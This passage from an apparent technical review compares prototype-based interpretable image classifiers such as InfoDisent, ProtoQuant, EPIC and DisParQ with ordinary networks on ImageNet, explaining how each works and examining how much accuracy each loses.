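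It also isn't clear how much of the better score a person would notice. Going from ten single-part prototypes per species to two raises sparsity from 0.1 to 0.5, which alone adds 13 points to the average of the three measures and accounts for the whole improvement in the middle column. The prototypes might be fewer but no more meaningful, although Willard and colleagues show examples in which the matched regions are tighter and more consistent.

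Carmichael and colleagues point out weaknesses in the other two measures. Both check which annotated bird parts fall inside a window of 72 by 72 pixels, regardless of which region the network responds to. A prototype counts as consistent if it lands on the same part in at least 80% of photographs. A prototype that follows the branch under a bird's feet could pass, because the annotations cover only the bird. Willard and colleagues acknowledge that their score captures only some of what makes a prototype useful, and that they weighted the three measures equally because they had no better rule.

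*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) builds on the idea of a Rashomon set, the collection of all models that perform about equally well on the same data. The method trains one reference ProtoPNet and then computes part of the Rashomon set around it, so that a person can switch to a different model when a prototype looks wrong. The researchers trained the reference models with cosine similarity and Bayesian optimisation, and for their accuracy experiments they kept the one with the highest validation accuracy after projection.

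## Prototype classifiers on ImageNet: InfoDisent and ProtoQuant

The comparisons above use datasets with at most 200 classes, usually all of one kind of object. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, as varied as hens and picket fences. It also has far more training photographs per class, so a constraint that limits memorising helps less, and any loss of accuracy should be easier to see.

### Why the ImageNet scores were missing

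For years, papers on part-prototype networks did not report results on ImageNet. Struski and colleagues, who introduced InfoDisent in 2024, write that existing prototype models did not perform well on it and so "lack evaluation results". They don't say how badly any of them did. The ImageNet tables in their paper and in three later ones, from 2025 and 2026, list ordinary networks, InfoDisent and each paper's own model, but no ProtoPNet.

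Janusz and colleagues compare ten prototype models and mark only InfoDisent, EPIC (a 2025 method) and their own ProtoQuant as generalising to ImageNet. They leave the entries for ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and five others blank. A blank could mean that a model scored poorly on ImageNet or that nobody tested it there, so we can't tell how much accuracy ProtoPNet would lose.

In a slide presentation, Struski (2024) suggests that this is because prototypes pick out local differences. That works for datasets of birds, dogs or cars, whose classes are variations on one general class, but not for ImageNet, whose classes are more varied. A sparrow's head can be compared with another sparrow's, while a hen and a picket fence have no parts in common. This explanation is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it. ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, so comparing the accuracy gap on those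 breeds with the gap on the other classes would test it.

Another possible reason is the computation needed for tuning. The prototype layer itself adds little. With 10 prototypes per class, a model compares 10,000 prototypes with 49 patches. If each vector has 128 numbers, that takes about 63 million multiplications per image, against roughly 4 billion for a ResNet-50 backbone. But ImageNet has 214 times as many training photographs as CUB, so the 12 GPU-day tuning search that Willard and colleagues ran for each bird model would take about 2,600 GPU-days if the time grew in proportion.

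### Deep Nearest Centroids: comparing whole images

One kind of example-based classifier did reach ImageNet early. Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, replaced the last layer of standard networks with a comparison between whole images. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote about TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet.)

The backbone averages its feature map into a single vector for the image, as an ordinary network does. Each class has four "sub-centroids", each the average vector of a cluster of similar training images from that class. A class such as "goose" might have one for geese in flight and another for geese on grass. The last layer has no weights to learn, and the network predicts the class whose sub-centroid is nearest to the image's vector. During training, the probability of a class depends on the distance to its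 nearest sub-centroid. The network regroups the images and updates the averages as its features change.

The researchers trained each pair of networks from scratch with the same settings. The Swin networks in the table are transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. A negative gap means the nearest-centroid network was more accurate.

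| Backbone | Ordinary network (%) | Deep Nearest Centroids (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Gap in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.20 | 76.49 | −0.29 | −145 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.52 | 77.80 | −0.28 | −140 |
| Swin-S | 83.02 | 83.26 | −0.24 | −120 |
| Swin-B | 83.36 | 83.68 | −0.32 | −160 |

Each lead is close to 0.3 points, which is about the smallest gap that can be reliably detected with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The four results are better evidence that the comparison with prototypes does not reduce accuracy than that it improves accuracy.

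Wang, Han and colleagues also tried an equivalent of ProtoPNet's projection. They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, tied each sub-centroid to the closest training image, and then trained for 10 more epochs with the sub-centroids fixed to those images. A person can then look at the four photographs that represent a class. Accuracy fell from 76.49% to 76.37%, still above the ordinary network's 76.20%. Reducing the number of sub-centroids per class from four to one had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 77.80% to 77.31%.

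These results suggest that classification by resemblance to stored examples can work on a dataset as varied as ImageNet. Four examples per class were enough, and they could be real photographs. Deep Nearest Centroids averages over the whole image instead of comparing parts, so it can show that two photographs are similar but not which region made them similar. It also trains the backbone for its own way of classifying. InfoDisent and ProtoQuant compare parts and keep the backbone frozen, so if they lose accuracy, those two differences are the first explanations to check.

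### How InfoDisent works

InfoDisent keeps a trained network's backbone and replaces the averaging and the classification layer that follow it. A prediction takes four steps:

1. The frozen backbone turns the image into a grid of cells, each holding one number per channel. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels and ViT-B/16, a transformer, has 768.
2. A learned matrix rotates the list of numbers in every cell.
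3. For each rotated channel, InfoDisent keeps only the strongest positive value and the strongest negative value anywhere in the grid, and adds them together.
4. The class score is a weighted sum of the results, and no weight may be negative.

The rotation in the second step rearranges information without losing any. Suppose a pattern gives 3 on one channel and 4 on another. A rotation can turn this pair into 5 and 0, so one channel carries the whole pattern. The rotation matrix is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. To keep it orthogonal during training, Struski and colleagues compute it as U = exp(W − Wᵀ), where W is a matrix that training can adjust freely.

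Each rotated channel serves as a prototype. Its value in a cell is the dot product of that cell's vector with one row of U, so the row is a stored vector that InfoDisent compares with every patch. InfoDisent shows people each prototype as the five training images that activate it most, with a box around the matching region. It has no projection step, so the row may not equal the vector of any real patch.

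The third step is the formula

score = max(ReLU(K)) − max(ReLU(−K))

where K is the grid of values for one channel and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This invented example shows how the score differs from an average, using a grid of only four cells.

| Channel | Values in the four cells | Average | InfoDisent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp match | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
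| Even texture | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Three matches and one opposite | 3.0, 2.0, 2.0, −3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

InfoDisent clearly separates the first two channels, which an ordinary network can't distinguish. But InfoDisent gives the third channel a score of zero, although three of its four cells match the pattern well.

Choosing a single maximum makes training difficult because only the chosen cell receives a signal. Struski and colleagues therefore train with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise and takes an average weighted towards the largest value. They lower a temperature parameter from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the average closer to a single choice, and switch to choosing a single maximum at the end.

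### Which of these steps can reduce accuracy

Two of the four steps can't reduce accuracy by themselves. Averaging the rotated cells gives the same result as rotating the averaged cells, so an ordinary last layer could undo the rotation exactly by multiplying its weights by Uᵀ.

Banning negative weights doesn't restrict the predictions either, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose a channel that responds to stripes has a weight of 2 for zebra, 0.5 for picket fence and −1 for horse. Adding 1 to all three gives 3, 1.5 and 0. Every class score rises by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Any set of weights can be made non-negative in this way, one channel at a time. A classifier without negative weights can therefore still use evidence against a class, since the horse's weight of 0 lowers its probability as much as −1 did. The ban affects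 accuracy only when most of the weights must also be zero, as in PIP-Net, or when it makes training harder.

That leaves the pooling in the third step and the quality of the training. The pooling is riskier with a frozen backbone because the features can't adapt to it. That adaptation seems to matter, since taking the maximum reduced accuracy far more in Carretero and colleagues' ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny than in their complete prototype model.

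### InfoDisent's results

The scores for the transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-S and MaxViT) come from Struski and colleagues. The scores for the convolutional networks come from *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with InfoDisent.

| Backbone | Ordinary network (%) | InfoDisent (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Gap in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 9.2 | 4,600 |
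| ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 13.0 | 6,500 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 7.8 | 3,900 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.4 | 82.8 | 1.6 | 800 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 1.9 | 950 |
| Swin-S | 83.4 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| MaxViT | 83.4 | 83.3 | 0.1 | 50 |

Struski and colleagues say that InfoDisent "matches the performance of these classical models" and explains its predictions better. The accuracy claim holds for MaxViT, where the difference could easily be due to chance. On the other six backbones, the ordinary network is clearly more accurate. InfoDisent makes a moderate 10% to 12% more mistakes on ConvNeXt-Large, ViT-B/16 and Swin-S. On the three older convolutional networks, it lowers accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points, and the ResNet-50 makes 68% more mistakes. The ResNet-50 with InfoDisent is less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-34, a smaller network.

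The baselines also vary a little between papers. Borycki and colleagues list the ordinary Swin-S at 83.7%, which would make the gap for Swin-S 2.3 points. Neither this variation nor any plausible amount of chance changes the overall conclusion. But on birds and dogs, InfoDisent was usually within a point or so of its baselines or ahead of them.

Struski and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people, by showing participants the explanations for a network's two most likely classes and asking which class it had predicted. Participants gave 1,200 answers for each dataset and were right 59% of the time on ImageNet and 65% on birds, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore helped only a little on ImageNet.

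### How ProtoQuant works

ProtoQuant (Janusz and colleagues, February 2026) also puts an interpretable last part on a frozen backbone, but it finds its prototypes in a separate stage, without class labels.

In that first stage, ProtoQuant learns a "codebook", a list of vectors that summarise the patches the backbone produces. It matches each patch with the code that has the highest cosine similarity to it, then moves that code closer to the patch. The backbone is frozen, so only the codes move, and each one settles near the average of its assigned patches, much as in k-means clustering. As a rule of thumb, Janusz and colleagues use ten times as many codes as classes, which would be about 10,000 for ImageNet. To check the codebook, they replace each patch with its nearest code and measure how well the network's original last layer still classifies the images.

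The second stage trains the new classifier while the codebook and the backbone stay fixed. Each code is a prototype, and a prediction takes three steps:

1. ProtoQuant computes the cosine similarity between each patch and every code, then applies a sharp softmax across the codes. The codes compete for the patch, and the shares add up to 1.
2. For each code, it keeps the highest share that the code wins anywhere in the image.
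3. The class scores are weighted sums of these values, again without negative weights.

A temperature, α, controls how sharp the competition is. Suppose a patch has cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 with three codes. Dividing them by an α of 0.1 before the softmax gives shares of 88%, 12% and 0.2%. The published formula multiplies by α instead, which would give nearly equal shares of 34%, 34% and 32%. Janusz and colleagues set α to 0.1 and say that smaller values sharpen the competition, so they probably divided by α.

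ProtoQuant differs from InfoDisent in three ways that could affect accuracy. Its number of prototypes doesn't depend on the number of channels. Its similarities ignore the lengths of the feature vectors, which affect InfoDisent's dot products. Its codes also stay close to the training data because they summarise patches that occur there, although each code is normally an average of many patches, whereas ProtoPNet's projection sets each prototype to a single real patch.

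ViT-B/16 needed an extra change. A standard vision transformer classifies an image from a classification token, an additional vector that gathers information from all the patches. The token has no location in the image, so it can't be shown as a part. Janusz and colleagues discarded it and fine-tuned the network to classify from the average of its patches.

### ProtoQuant's results

The ProtoQuant scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

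| Backbone | Ordinary network (%) | InfoDisent (%) | ProtoQuant (%) | ProtoQuant's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 67.80 | 77.86 | 2.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.80 | 82.87 | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/16, patch average | 80.70 | 79.20 | 80.13 | 0.57 |

On ResNet-50, InfoDisent loses 13 points of accuracy compared with the ordinary network, while ProtoQuant loses about 3. ProtoQuant still makes 16% more mistakes than the ordinary network, or about 1,500 more on the validation photographs. On ConvNeXt-Large, the two methods are effectively tied, with ProtoQuant classifying 35 more photographs correctly. Its gap to the ordinary network there would be 1.5 points with the 84.4% baseline that Borycki and colleagues give.

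ProtoQuant's accuracy loss on ViT-B/16 depends on the choice of baseline. It scores 0.57 points below the patch-average network, only just more than chance could explain under the strictest assumption. The ordinary network with its usual classification token scores 81.07%, which is 0.94 points above ProtoQuant. The first gap is the loss from the prototypes alone, and the second is what someone who already uses a standard ViT-B/16 would give up. ProtoQuant's 0.93-point lead over InfoDisent on this backbone is hard to interpret, because InfoDisent may not have had the benefit of the fine-tuning.

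ProtoQuant's scores may be slightly too high because of how Janusz and colleagues choose the final version. In each 30-epoch stage, they keep the version with the highest validation accuracy, and they also report validation accuracy. If they use the same 50,000 photographs for choosing and reporting, picking the best of 30 equally good versions would add about 0.2 points by luck. That is small compared with the loss on ResNet-50 but about a third of the 0.57-point gap on ViT-B/16.

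### Why ResNet-50 loses the most

Janusz and colleagues suggest that ProtoQuant's accuracy depends on the quality of the backbone's features, because a codebook captures meaningful patterns better when the features separate them clearly. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this quality. The ordinary ResNet-50 (80.85%) scores slightly higher than the ViT-B/16 with patch averages (80.70%) but loses five times as much accuracy with ProtoQuant, so the explanation would need a separate measure of how well organised the features are.

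InfoDisent also loses 9.2 points on ResNet-34 and 7.8 on DenseNet-121, so its large loss on ResNet-50 is not an exception. A shortage of prototypes doesn't explain the loss either. InfoDisent has one prototype per channel, which gives ResNet-50 2,048 prototypes and Swin-S 768, yet Swin-S loses only 2 points.

ProtoQuant also combines a frozen ResNet-50, maximum pooling and non-negative weights, but it loses 3 points of accuracy where InfoDisent loses 13. The other 10 points must come from something specific to InfoDisent, such as its rotation, its way of combining positive and negative values, or its training. ProtoQuant's training used several strong augmentations, including MixUp and CutMix, and a learning-rate search, so part of its improvement over InfoDisent may be unrelated to the codebook.

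Struski and colleagues measured how InfoDisent changes the correlation between channels. Lower correlation is one sign that the rotation has separated the patterns. On ImageNet, their correlation measure fell from 6.5 to 3.0 for ResNet-50, where accuracy fell most, and didn't change for ViT-B/16 or SwinV2-S, a later version of Swin-S. Separating the patterns may not explain the loss of accuracy, though, because for DenseNet-121 the measure rose from 4.5 to 8.4 and accuracy still fell by 7.8 points.

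Three other explanations are conjectures that the published results neither confirm nor exclude:

- Patches in newer networks may each contain more information about the whole image. Attention lets any patch in a ViT draw directly on all the others, so keeping one patch and dropping the rest may lose little. In a ResNet, information about the whole image may be spread over many cells. A test would be to train an ordinary classifier on one cell at a time and see how accurate it is for each backbone.
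- The lengths of the feature vectors may matter. ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt normalise each patch's vector near the end of the network, and ResNets and DenseNets don't. A few very long vectors could then dominate InfoDisent's maximum. ProtoQuant ignores length, which would fit its much smaller loss on ResNet-50.
- The pretrained weights may not match. ResNet-50 weights from the older training recipe score about 76.2%, and InfoDisent's 67.8% is 8.4 points below that, in line with its losses on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Borycki and colleagues pair the 67.8% with a baseline of 80.8%, the accuracy of the newer weights. If InfoDisent was trained on the older ones, about a third of its 13-point loss comes from the comparison, as with the ResNet-50 baselines on birds.

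The third possibility is the easiest to check, and training InfoDisent on both sets of weights would do it. A researcher could also isolate the effect of the pooling by replacing the average pooling in an ordinary frozen ResNet-50 with InfoDisent's formula, leaving out the rotation and retraining only the last layer.

### SIDE and the lack of independent tests

InfoDisent was designed to give sparse evidence, but it keeps one value for each channel and uses every channel, so a single prediction on SwinV2-S draws on 768 prototypes. In an example from *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025), the four strongest prototypes account for only 30% of the winning class's score.

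SIDE extends InfoDisent to fix this. A trainable layer first expands the channels, so the number of prototypes no longer depends on the backbone. SIDE then uses the sigmoid function to turn each class's score into a probability independently of the other classes, so a photograph of a snake can get high probabilities for several similar species at once. After a first round of training, SIDE keeps only the strongest links between prototypes and classes, an average of ten per class in the main version, and sets the rest to zero. Two more rounds of training recover most of the accuracy lost to this pruning and push the network towards activating one class per image.

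| Model on SwinV2-S | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in total | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.4 | – | – |
| InfoDisent | 81.4 | 768 | 768 |
| SIDE, up to 10 links per class on average | 82.6 | 1,340 | 8.6 |
| SIDE, up to 7 links per class on average | 81.6 | 947 | 6.9 |

The main version of SIDE scores 82.6% in Dubovik and colleagues' table, 1.2 points above InfoDisent and 0.8 points, or 400 photographs, below the ordinary network. They give 82.8% in their text and say that SIDE closes 75% of InfoDisent's gap to the ordinary network, but the two scores work out to 60% and 70%. With either score, SIDE is more accurate than InfoDisent while using about 1% as many prototypes per prediction, so InfoDisent's longer explanations gave it no advantage in accuracy on this backbone. It isn't clear which change helped most, because SIDE has more prototypes overall,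 a different loss and a longer training procedure.

SIDE's ImageNet experiments use only SwinV2-S, where InfoDisent had lost just 2 points, so they don't show whether the same changes would help on ResNet-50. The scores for the ordinary SwinV2-S and for InfoDisent match those Struski and colleagues list for Swin-S, so the two papers may be describing the same network.

None of these papers is an independent test of another. InfoDisent, EPIC, SIDE and ProtoQuant all have authors at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and each later paper shares at least one author with InfoDisent. The InfoDisent scores match to the decimal across papers, so the later papers probably reprinted them. The ResNet-50 result is the most useful one for another group to check, because InfoDisent and ProtoQuant differ by 10 points on that network.

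## Prototypes added to networks that are left unchanged

InfoDisent and ProtoQuant freeze the backbone but replace the layers that turn its features into a class. On a ResNet-50, this lowers ImageNet accuracy by 3 to 13 points. EPIC and DisParQ report gaps of 0 and 0.2 points. EPIC keeps the original classification layer and changes only the features that layer receives. DisParQ describes the image as a set of parts and trains a decoder to recover the backbone's own output from that description. The accuracy gap was meant to measure how much accuracy a network loses when it has to decide by comparing parts with prototypes. Neither score is in serious doubt, but it is less clear that EPIC and DisParQ still decide this way.

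### EPIC rewrites the last layer

EPIC, by Borycki and colleagues, recombines the backbone's channels much as InfoDisent's rotation does, but it keeps the original average pooling and adjusts the original classification layer to undo the recombination.

The method needs a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer with weights A. EPIC multiplies the feature vector z of every cell by an invertible matrix U, then multiplies the last layer's weights by the inverse of U. The class scores become

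(A U⁻¹) × average(U z) = A U⁻¹ U × average(z) = A × average(z)

Averaging is linear, so the matrix can move outside the average, where it cancels with its inverse. Each image therefore gets the same class scores as in the original network.

The pattern in the InfoDisent example gives 3 on one channel and 4 on another. If a class has weights of 2 and 1 for those channels, the pattern adds 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 to the class score. The rotation turns the pair into (5, 0), and its inverse turns the weights into 2 and −1. The pattern still adds 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10, but all of it now comes from one channel.

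As in InfoDisent, each channel serves as a prototype, shown as the five training images where it is strongest. Training makes the channels purer. EPIC measures a channel's purity on an image by finding the cell where the channel is strongest and dividing the channel's value there by the length of the cell's whole vector. In the example, the stronger channel has a purity of 4/5 before the rotation and 5/5 after it. Borycki and colleagues train only U, for 20 epochs. They start with the 100 strongest images for each channel and reduce this to 5, picking the images again every two epochs because changing U changes which images are strongest. On ImageNet, training takes up to 16 hours on a single GPU.

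The EPIC paper also measures accuracy, to check that rounding errors in the extra multiplications did not reduce it. On ImageNet, EPIC matched the original network to one decimal place on all five backbones, from ResNet-34 (73.3%) to ConvNeXt-Large (84.4%). The one exception in the paper's other results is on Stanford Dogs, where the ordinary DenseNet-121 has 84.1% and EPIC 75.4%. The algebra rules out a gap of 8.7 points, and ProtoPNet's score in the same column is also 75.4%, so EPIC's score is probably a copying error.

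### What a gap of zero can show

EPIC has the same accuracy for any invertible U, including one that changes nothing. Borycki and colleagues show prototypes for the channels of an ordinary network before U is trained. For a photograph of a blue jay, these prototypes are more or less random images. That network is as accurate as the one with coherent prototypes, so accuracy here does not measure the quality of the explanations.

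Borycki and colleagues claim that EPIC is the first method for already trained networks to replicate the core explanatory power of prototype models. The claim is reasonable because the class score is exactly a sum with one term per channel, the same form as ProtoPNet's scoring sheet. EPIC also tied with the best explanation method for ResNet-50 on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds whose parts researchers can delete to check whether an explanation identified the parts that mattered.

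A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its final convolutional layer, and EPIC shows people only a few of them. To pick these, it sets negative channel values to zero, multiplies the rest by the weights of the predicted class and keeps the channels with the largest results.

| Channel | Average value | Weight for the class | Contribution | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
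| 3 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 1.8 | No |
| 4 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | No |

The class score is 4.4. Channel 3 adds more to this score than channel 2, but a person never sees channel 3 because its value is negative. A person also never sees channel 4, which counts against the class. InfoDisent and PIP-Net avoid negative weights for this reason.

The yellow box that EPIC draws on the photograph marks where a channel is most active, but the class score uses the channel's average over the whole grid. A channel with one sharp match can contribute as much as a channel with a faint response everywhere, and the box represents only the first one well.

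In user studies, EPIC's explanations helped people a little. Borycki and colleagues recruited 60 participants per dataset and asked each 20 questions. In the test that Struski and colleagues also used, participants picked the predicted class from two options. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds with EPIC, compared with 59.3% and 64.7% for InfoDisent. The ImageNet difference could be chance, but the bird difference is nearly five standard errors if the answers are independent.

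In a second test, participants judged whether the network's predictions were right. With EPIC, they recognised 61% of the correct bird predictions but only 29% of the wrong ones, compared with 43% of the wrong ones for InfoDisent. So EPIC, which loses no accuracy, had less useful explanations on birds, though the two methods were tested in separate studies.

EPIC also can't explain networks without average pooling, because its algebra requires it. This excludes the standard vision transformer, which classifies from its classification token.

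### DisParQ describes the image in parts

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, start from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. Such general-purpose pretrained networks are often called foundation models. DINOv2 gives a vector for each patch and a classification token that summarises the image. An ordinary linear classifier on that token, a linear probe, is the baseline. DisParQ tries to rebuild the token from a description made only of parts:

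1. The frozen backbone turns the image into a 16 by 16 grid. DisParQ mixes the patch vectors from the last four blocks of the backbone and enlarges the grid to 32 by 32 with another pretrained network.
2. It measures the squared distance between each of the 1,024 locations and each of 1,024 prototypes (the two numbers are equal by coincidence). The prototypes compete for each location, and DisParQ keeps the 16 with the largest average share of the image, after a correction that stops a few prototypes from winning everywhere.
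3. Each location goes to the closest of those 16, so no two prototypes overlap.
4. For each prototype, DisParQ averages the features in its region and subtracts the prototype, after scaling both to length 1. The difference records how this wheel differs from a typical wheel. DisParQ then replaces it with an appearance code.
5. A small transformer, the decoder, reads the prototype, appearance code and position for every location and predicts the classification token.

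The appearance code comes from product quantization, which splits a vector of 768 numbers into 16 groups of 48 and replaces each group with one of 64 stored versions. Each prototype has its own stored versions, which can combine in 64¹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) ways, so a "wheel" prototype can have many appearances.

Pardyl and colleagues train DisParQ without class labels. The main loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and the real classification token, and further terms encourage regions that are connected, distinct and stable when the image is rotated or shifted. In the first stage, a part's appearance can be any vector. In the second, the researchers freeze the prototypes and learn the codes. They then train a linear probe on the predicted token.

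### DisParQ's accuracy

The table compares DisParQ with a linear probe on the same DINOv2 backbone. It also lists DN-CBM and CFM, two methods that explain images through concepts named in words. Both use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Places365 has 365 kinds of scene and 36,500 validation photographs.

| Method | Backbone | ImageNet: probe / method (%) | Gap | Places365: probe / method (%) | Gap |
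|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | DINOv2 | 83.4 / 83.2 | 0.2 | 55.4 / 55.3 | 0.1 |
| DN-CBM | CLIP | 80.2 / 79.5 | 0.7 | 55.1 / 55.1 | 0.0 |
| CFM | CLIP | 80.2 / 78.9 | 1.3 | 55.1 / 55.4 | −0.3 |

DisParQ's accuracy gaps amount to about 100 photographs on ImageNet and 37 on Places365, and both could easily be due to chance. Places365 is the weaker test because neither CLIP method loses accuracy there either.

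Pardyl and colleagues emphasise that DisParQ is 3.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than DN-CBM, the best of the CLIP methods. But DisParQ uses DINOv2, which is 3.2 points more accurate than CLIP, so the method accounts for only half a point of the difference. The small gap between DisParQ and DINOv2 is better evidence for the method, since eight CLIP methods with a linear probe lose between 0.7 and 9.7 points on ImageNet.

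The accuracy gap depends on the backbone. Pardyl and colleagues tried DisParQ on six frozen networks using PartImageNet, a set of 158 classes with annotated object parts. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points on DINOv2, 1.4 on CLIP, 1.9 on DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and 3.5 on CLIP-DINOiser, a CLIP model adapted for finer detail. The settings were probably tuned for DINOv2, and each backbone had one run. PartImageNet has 1,206 validation photographs, so differences below roughly 2 points are uncertain.

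The baseline is a probe on frozen DINOv2 features. Fine-tuning all of DINOv2 would probably make the baseline more accurate and the gap larger, but the probe is the right comparison for someone who already uses DINOv2 frozen.

### Where the accuracy comes from

The 16 prototypes and their positions don't account for all of the accuracy. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the appearance codes on PartImageNet and retrained the decoder, accuracy fell by 12.2 points, from 89.0% to 76.7%, which doubled the error rate. They didn't report this test on ImageNet. Leaving appearance out from the start, so that the prototypes could adapt, still lowered accuracy by 9.0 points.

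A 6-bit code, which picks one of 64 appearances for each prototype, recovers most of the lost accuracy. It reaches 87.3%, 1.7 points below the full 96-bit code. A person could look through 64 kinds of wheel, for example, so this version might be much easier to interpret. Its accuracy on ImageNet would be useful to know.

In experiments that use the first training stage, Pardyl and colleagues also changed other parts of the method and measured accuracy and consistency. Consistency is how well one prototype overlaps the same annotated part across images, on a scale of 0 to 100.

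| Change | Accuracy (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 4 prototypes per image instead of 16 | 89.5 → 90.0 | 16.3 → 3.8 |
| 8,192 prototypes in total instead of 1,024 | 89.5 → 89.9 | 16.3 → 5.8 |
| No term for smooth regions | 89.5 → 89.4 | 15.1 → 7.2 |
| No replacement of unused prototypes | 89.5 → 87.2 | 15.1 → 6.5 |
| Averaging instead of the decoder's transformer blocks | 89.5 → 88.2 | 15.1 → 14.1 |

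In the first three rows, consistency falls by between half and three quarters while accuracy barely changes. With four prototypes per image, a prototype no longer represents any particular part, yet the classifier works just as well. Pardyl and colleagues also warn that accuracy alone doesn't identify a useful number of prototypes. The fourth row shows that accuracy does change when many prototypes go unused, but it is a poor guide to whether the parts are meaningful.

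### The case that the prediction rests on the prototypes

The decoder receives only a description of each image, made up of the list of 16 prototypes, the map of where they are and the appearance codes. All of these are whole numbers, whereas ProtoPNet's similarity scores are continuous. Pardyl and colleagues argue that, because the decoder has no access to the original features, the description must contain what the classifier needs if the decoder can still rebuild the classification token from it.

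The description is also small, at 5,792 bits. The list of prototypes takes 160, the map 4,096 and the appearance codes 1,536. The classification token has 768 numbers, which take 24,576 bits at the usual precision of 32 bits each.

This structure lets researchers test an explanation by changing the description. To measure a prototype's contribution, Pardyl and colleagues delete it, give its locations to the strongest remaining prototype and decode again. The contribution is the resulting drop in the predicted class's score. In their examples, the four largest contributions account for 56% to 100% of all positive drops.

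People could also recognise the prototypes. In a study with 120 participants, each person saw examples of a prototype and chose the matching region among four in a new image. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ and 60% for PIP-Net, where guessing gives at most 25%. The task did not test whether people could predict the class from the prototype.

### The case that the constraint is looser

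The description is much smaller than the classification token, but it can hold far more information than is needed to name the class. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, and a single appearance code has 96. The code for a "dog's nose" prototype could therefore include the breed, so the decoder could use it to identify a Labrador while a person sees only "nose". Pardyl and colleagues found signs of this when they compared one prototype's appearance codes across images and saw that the codes grouped by the class of the image. They list this as a limitation and attribute it to the backbone's features.

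DisParQ's features also include information from outside the regions it displays. Each patch vector in DINOv2 already contains information from the rest of the image, and DisParQ averages a region's features with soft weights that extend beyond its visible border. A nose's appearance code can therefore include some of the ear. This is another form of Carmichael and colleagues' objection to ProtoPNet's boxes.

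There is a lot of learned computation between the description and the class. The decoder has about 23 million weights and the stored appearances another 50 million, not far from the size of the backbone. The decoder outputs a vector of 768 numbers without clear meanings, which is classified by an ordinary linear layer, the kind of last layer that prototype models were designed to replace.

For this reason, the contributions don't add up to the class score, as Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a head and a wing each identify a species on their own. Deleting either one leaves the score almost unchanged, so both get a contribution near zero although together they decide the answer. In ProtoPNet, each would add its own points to the class score. The explanations also come from a different linear classifier, trained with its own settings, than the one that reached 83.2%.

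The table sets both methods against the four constraints that could cost ProtoPNet accuracy.

| Constraint | ProtoPNet | EPIC | DisParQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score comes from the best-matching patch | Yes | No, the average of all patches | No, the decoder reads every location |
| Prototype is a real training patch | Yes, after projection | No | No |
| Little evidence against a class | Yes | No | No |
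| Few prototypes | 10 per class | One per channel, 2,048 in a ResNet-50 | 16 per image, out of 1,024 |

EPIC meets none of the four, and DisParQ meets only the last, so neither can show that ProtoPNet's constraints don't reduce accuracy. DisParQ does show that a short, discrete list of parts with detailed appearance codes can hold nearly all the information that a linear classifier gets from DINOv2. This finding is about the backbone's features, and it is weaker than the claim that a classifier deciding by resemblance can match an unconstrained network's accuracy.

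DisParQ's experiments suggest how much accuracy a stricter version would lose. This version replaces the decoder's transformer blocks with averaging, so each location adds its own term to the class scores, apart from one scaling factor for the whole image. A person could read off what each prototype contributed. It scored 1.3 points lower on PartImageNet, a difference of about 15 photographs. All the runs used the same 1,206 photographs, so the true loss could be close to zero or twice as large. Repeating the experiment on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs would give a much more precise estimate.

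### Stricter prototypes on frozen features

Pardyl and colleagues also put PIP-Net and ProtoQuant on the frozen DINOv2 and tested them on PartImageNet. A new linear probe on their prototype scores reached 87.5% for PIP-Net and 87.8% for ProtoQuant, against 89.3% for the probe on the classification token and 89.2% for DisParQ. The gaps to the classification token probe, 1.8 and 1.5 points, are only about 22 and 18 photographs. They probably understate how much accuracy the original designs lose, because the new probe, unlike the models' own classifiers, can use negative weights.

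Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, keep more of ProtoPNet's rules. Their prototypes also come from a frozen backbone, a transformer trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. For each class, they discard background patches and divide the rest evenly among the class's prototypes, so that no single prototype collects them all. Each prototype is the running average of its patches. A class's score is a weighted average of the best match in the image for each of only its own prototypes.

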